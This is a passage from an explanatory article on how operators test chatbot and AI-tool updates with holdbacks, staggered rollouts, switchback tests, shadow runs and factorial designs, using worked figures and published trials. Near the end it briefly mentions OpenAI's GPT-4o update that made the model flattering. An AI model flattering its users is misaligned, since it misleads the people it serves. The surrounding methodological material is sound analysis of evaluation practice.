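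Vogt and colleagues mention separate work in which many people objected to experiments even when told that participants would give consent. They also note that ethics boards usually waive consent for low-risk trials when asking for it would make the trial impractical, for example because the results would no longer apply to ordinary practice. A test of a slightly shorter default thinking time would fit that description, but a test of a version designed to make users feel emotionally close to a chatbot would not. Volunteers are the better choice for the second test, even though the results may not apply to everyone.

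## Ways to update almost everyone and keep a comparison

An operator can learn what an update caused without making half its users wait for it. It can keep a few users on the old version, randomise the order in which customers get the update, switch the whole service back and forth between versions, or have the new model answer copies of real requests in the background. In some respect, the operator learns less from each of these designs than from splitting users evenly between the two versions.

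### Holding back a small group

In a holdback, the operator gives the update to everyone except a small random group, often 5% of users, who stay on the old version for a set time. If the operator has already run a test, it should choose the holdback group from the test's comparison group so that nobody has to go back to the old version. The difference between the two groups on any date estimates the update's effect on that date, so the operator can see whether an early gain lasts.

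The main weakness is low precision. The variance of a comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so holding back 5% of users makes the standard error √(21.05/4) ≈ 2.3 times that of an even split. The table shows the margins of error if each user attempts one task and 70% complete it.

| Users in total | Even split | 5% held back |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | ±1.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| 1 million | ±0.18 points | ±0.41 points |

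The operator of a large chatbot can accept this loss of precision, but a small service would miss most realistic effects.

*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports an 11-month holdback at a delivery app. Software agents from Aampe decided what messages to send to 90% of 8.8 million inactive customers, and when and how to send them. The other 10% got the app's usual messages. For the first four months, marketers kept giving the agents new material. After that, the agents worked alone.

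| Measure, compared with the holdback | With marketers | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a customer opened the app from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with an order or similar action | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

After the marketers stopped, the gains levelled off, then declined towards the end of the trial. Without the holdback, the app's operators could easily have mistaken this decline for a seasonal one. But Jeunen and colleagues work for Aampe, and they compared its system with the app's ordinary messages, not with an older version of the system. The holdback also can't show that the marketers' absence caused the decline, because customers might have tired of the messages anyway.

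A holdback works best for an update whose effect may change slowly, such as a new chatbot personality. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pinterest in which a gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%, and another at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Xu and colleagues also recommend a holdback when users need time to discover a feature, or when the effect is so large that the company will include it in its financial forecasts. They advise against making it a routine last step, because nobody learned anything from most long holdbacks at LinkedIn.

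Keeping people back becomes hard to justify once no likely result would change the operator's decision. Suppose an update raises task completion by two percentage points, and each of a million users does one task a day. Holding back 5% of them for 30 days costs

50,000 × 30 × 0.02 = 30,000 completed tasks.

Keeping a small group of users on the old version (a holdback) may be reasonable for finding out whether the update makes people dependent on the chatbot, but not for confirming a gain that the operator has already measured well. The operator should therefore state what it wants to learn and set an end date. It should end the holdback early if the old version turns out to have a serious fault, and draw a new group for each update so that the same people don't always wait.

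The operator also has to keep the old model running. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that companies selling AI to businesses often can't, because of the maintenance costs and the inconvenience of serving customers different versions. They then have to estimate the update's effect without random assignment. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month Pandora experiment in which such estimates of long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

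As in any test, giving a later update to only one group would spoil the comparison. Microsoft warns of a less visible problem when two versions share a component that learns from use. The old version improves from people's use of the new one, which shrinks the measured difference.

### Drawing lots for the start date

In a stepped-wedge design, every customer gets the update, but the operator randomises when each one gets it. Customers who are still waiting are the comparison group for those who already have it. The design suits business customers who need training or can't all switch on the same day, because they have to start at different times anyway.

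Suppose 12 organisations use a coding assistant. The operator randomly puts them into four groups of three and gives one more group the new version each week. The update raises the share of completed tasks by three percentage points. That share also rises by one point a week for other reasons. Results with the new version are in bold.

| Group | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
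| A | 70% | **74%** | **75%** | **76%** | **77%** |
| B | 70% | 71% | **75%** | **76%** | **77%** |
| C | 70% | 71% | 72% | **76%** | **77%** |
| D | 70% | 71% | 72% | 73% | **77%** |

The ten results with the new version average 76%, and the ten with the old version average 71%. An analyst who compared only these averages would attribute five points to the update instead of three. The other two points come from the difference in timing, because the results with the new version date from week 3 on average and those with the old version from week 1. With the same timing, an update that lowered completion by one point would appear to raise it by one.

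Comparing groups within the same week solves the problem. The difference is 74 − 71 = 3 points in week 1, 75 − 72 = 3 in week 2 and 76 − 73 = 3 in week 3. Real organisations also start at different levels, so analysts usually fit a model such as

Y = a + w + E × X,

where Y is an organisation's result in a given week, a is that organisation's usual level, w is the change common to all organisations that week, and X is 1 if the organisation has the update and 0 if it doesn't. E is the effect of the update.

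The main weakness is that the comparison ends once the last group starts, and it is often unbalanced before then. In the example, the comparison in week 1 is between three organisations with the update and nine without it, and by week 3 it is between nine with it and three without. If the effect grows with practice, the estimate also mixes organisations that have had the update for three weeks with others that have just received it. Longer steps help when outcomes take time to appear. In *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice*, a trial of a guide for heart patients, six hospitals switched after three, six or nine months.

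UW Health, a Wisconsin hospital system, used this design to test Abridge, an AI tool that listens to patient visits and drafts the clinician's notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that introducing the tool to everyone at once was impractical, and that the design guaranteed every participant access while separating the tool's effect from changes over time. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), 66 clinicians were due to start using it in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial.

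*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), which was not statistically significant because the researchers had split the usual 5% threshold between these two main outcomes. Clinicians knew whether they had the tool, which may have influenced their answers.

The clinicians also spent about 30 minutes less each day on work outside working hours, but this result depended on a few extreme values. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) found that without the top 3% of observations, the saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. A saving of about 20 minutes a day in writing notes depended much less on extreme values. The analysis adjusted for the calendar period, and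 the effects on burnout and fulfilment varied little over time.

Abridge could change its tool during the trial without telling the hospital, so Afshar and Baumann had no guarantee that it worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Every two weeks, a program checked for sudden changes in how much clinicians used the tool and how long they spent on notes. While some clinicians were still waiting for the tool, the program could compare them with those who had it. After week 13 nobody was waiting, so the program could only compare each period with the one before.

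An earlier pilot with 20 clinicians showed the limits of this monitoring. After staff simplified a note template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. A manual review of 797 visits revealed the problem. Use of the tool fell and time spent on notes rose in the same period, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

An operator that releases an update gradually because of limited server capacity could randomise the order in which users receive it, with little extra effort. If the release took a day, however, users with and without the update could be compared for less than a day.

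### Switching everyone back and forth

In a switchback test, the operator divides time into slots, such as days, and randomly picks which version everyone gets in each slot. It then compares the slots with the new version to those with the old. Because all users switch together, the result includes most effects that users have on each other. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) describes the design as a robust way to deal with such spillover.

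The amount of evidence depends mainly on the number of slots. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that these tests can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. Two weeks of daily slots provide only 14 assignments. If the completion rate typically varies by one percentage point from day to day, the margin of error will be more than a point, however many people use the chatbot.

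Shorter slots provide more assignments but worsen the design's main weakness, carry-over, in which the version used in one slot affects results in the next. Suppose the completion rate in slot t is

70 + 3Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁,

where Xₜ is 1 if the slot has the new version and 0 if it has the old one. Moving everyone to the new version permanently would raise the rate from 70% to 74%. If the operator simply alternates between versions, each slot with the new version follows one with the old and reaches 73%, while each slot with the old version follows one with the new and reaches 71%. The test finds an effect of two points instead of four. Choosing the slots at random raises the estimate to three points on average, which is still too low.

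The operator can correct this by keeping each version for at least two slots in a row and ignoring the first slot, which is called a burn-in period. The remaining slots show 74% and 70%. Hu and Wager calculated how much burn-in periods help when carry-over fades by a constant proportion over time. Halving the error of a standard switchback test requires a test about eight times as long. With well-chosen burn-in periods, it requires one only slightly more than four times as long, which is almost as good as having no carry-over. But the operator has to know roughly how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of preliminary switchback tests to find out.

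Carry-over is a particular problem for chatbots. If a conversation starts with the old model on Monday and continues with the new one on Tuesday, the old model's replies become part of the new model's input. A chatbot with memory may also use notes that the other version saved weeks earlier. The operator could let each conversation finish on the version that started it, but the saved notes would still pass between versions.

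Long conversations make this worse because each message depends on the one before. In a simplified model, Li uses one number for how strongly a reply affects the user's next request and another for how strongly a request affects the next reply. If their product is g, the influence of an early reply after k further turns is proportional to

gᵏ.

With g = 0.5, 3% of the influence remains after five turns, but with g = 0.9, 59% does. If g is 1 or more, the influence doesn't fade at all. A burn-in period of a few hours would therefore be enough for some conversations and far too short for others.

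Li points out that users who have learned not to ask the old model certain questions may not discover that a new one can answer them. A switchback test that changed models every day would give them little chance to find out, so it would probably underestimate the improvement.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists strong carry-over, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems among the reasons not to use switchback tests. Chatbots with memory often have all three. Switchback tests are better for changes to serving software, such as a new way of distributing requests across servers, because delays can be measured within seconds and a queue left over from the previous slot may clear in minutes. An ordinary test of such changes can be misleading because both groups use the same machines. Microsoft gives the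 example of stored search results, where the size of the store and whether both versions share it can give one an unfair speed advantage.

### Answering copies of real requests

In a shadow run, the operator copies live requests to the new model while users still see only the old model's answers. People or another model then score both sets of answers. The operator can use the scores to estimate how much better or worse the new model answers current requests, without showing users its bad answers. A shadow run is therefore a good first step for a tool that gives medical advice.

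If both models answer the same requests, much of the variation between easy and hard requests cancels out. When the two models' scores on the same request have a correlation of r, and equal variances, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − r),

instead of 2σ² when they answer different requests. With r = 0.6, the operator needs only 40% as many requests per model for the same precision. *PEAR* (2026), which describes a system for improving an industrial search engine, gives up this advantage at one stage. It compares the old and new versions on the same past requests, but then on separate groups of copied live requests. Versions that pass go on to a short test with real users.

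Copying live requests keeps the test up to date. When Williams and colleagues replayed recent ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Shadow runs are harder for agents, because a hidden agent that really sent emails or changed files would repeat what the live agent does. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the results of such actions, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex. They then asked a model to tell the real sessions from the imitations. At first it mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past results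 and read-only network services.

The main weakness remains that nobody reacts to the hidden answers. In Li's example of two models that draft emails, the better model did worse in a live test because its users went on to try harder tasks. A shadow run on the weaker model's second round of requests (80 routine and 10 difficult) would favour the better model, which would succeed on

(80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.7)/90 = 87.8%

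of them, compared with 83.3% for the weaker one.

This ranking is right, but the shadow run would include few of the difficult requests where the better model has an advantage. Li shows that the two kinds of test must agree if the difference between the models on identical requests is large enough compared with the change in what users ask. An operator can estimate both quantities from past data before deciding whether it needs a live test.

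*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses and suggests that they can assess accuracy, safety and the effect on people's work. Shadow runs can assess accuracy well, but they can't measure the effect on work, because advice that a doctor never sees can't change how the doctor works. The operator has to show the answers to somebody to measure that effect.

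Shadow runs can also make a randomised test more precise. When Microsoft tested a weather box in its search engine Bing, it first found no effect because few people in the test had searched for the weather. Microsoft solved this by recording, for each search by the comparison group, whether the system would have shown the box. It could then compare only the people in both groups whom the change could affect. Running both versions for every request can be slow and expensive, so Microsoft suggests doing the extra work after replying to the user, or running only the part under test.

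### Testing several updates at once

Operators often have more than one update ready. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's word limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, which made their effects hard to separate. An operator can avoid this by drawing lots separately for each update, which with two updates gives four equal groups. Suppose the updates are a new model and a new system prompt, and users complete these shares of their tasks:

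| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 69% |
| New model | 74% | 71% |

The new model adds 4 points with the old prompt and 2 with the new one, an average of 3. The new prompt subtracts 1 point with the old model and 3 with the new one, an average of 2. An operator that released both together would see a 1-point gain and might keep both. The table shows that it should release the new model and keep the old prompt.

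Assigning users to each experiment independently loses almost no precision in estimating average effects. With 40,000 users, 20,000 have the new model and 20,000 have the old one, just as they would if the operator were testing the model alone. Xu and colleagues note that most experiments at LinkedIn use independent assignment, so each can usually divide all the users evenly.

The two updates in the table also interact, because together they do worse than their separate effects suggest. If the effects simply added up, the combination would reach 70 + 4 − 1 = 73%, not 71%. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) calls such adding up additivity and sets it out as a condition for cases where other changes happen during a switchback test. Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. The estimate here is

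(71 − 69) − (74 − 70) = −2 points,

and it relies on four groups of 10,000 users instead of two groups of 20,000. Its standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Such interactions can matter a great deal. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Microsoft advises dividing a complex change into simple ones and testing each. That would help an operator learn what each part does, but the operator must also test the combination it plans to release.

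Five updates produce 32 combinations, too many to examine one by one. Some combinations may not work, for example if a prompt relies on a tool the old model lacks. The operator can leave those out, or test together the updates that are likely to interact and assign the rest independently.

Independent assignment also works with holdbacks. If an operator holds back each of two updates from a separate random 5% of users, 90.25% of users get both and 0.25% get neither. The operator can still estimate the effect of each update. But in a service with a million users, only 2,500 would get neither, which is too few to detect an interaction between the updates unless it is large.
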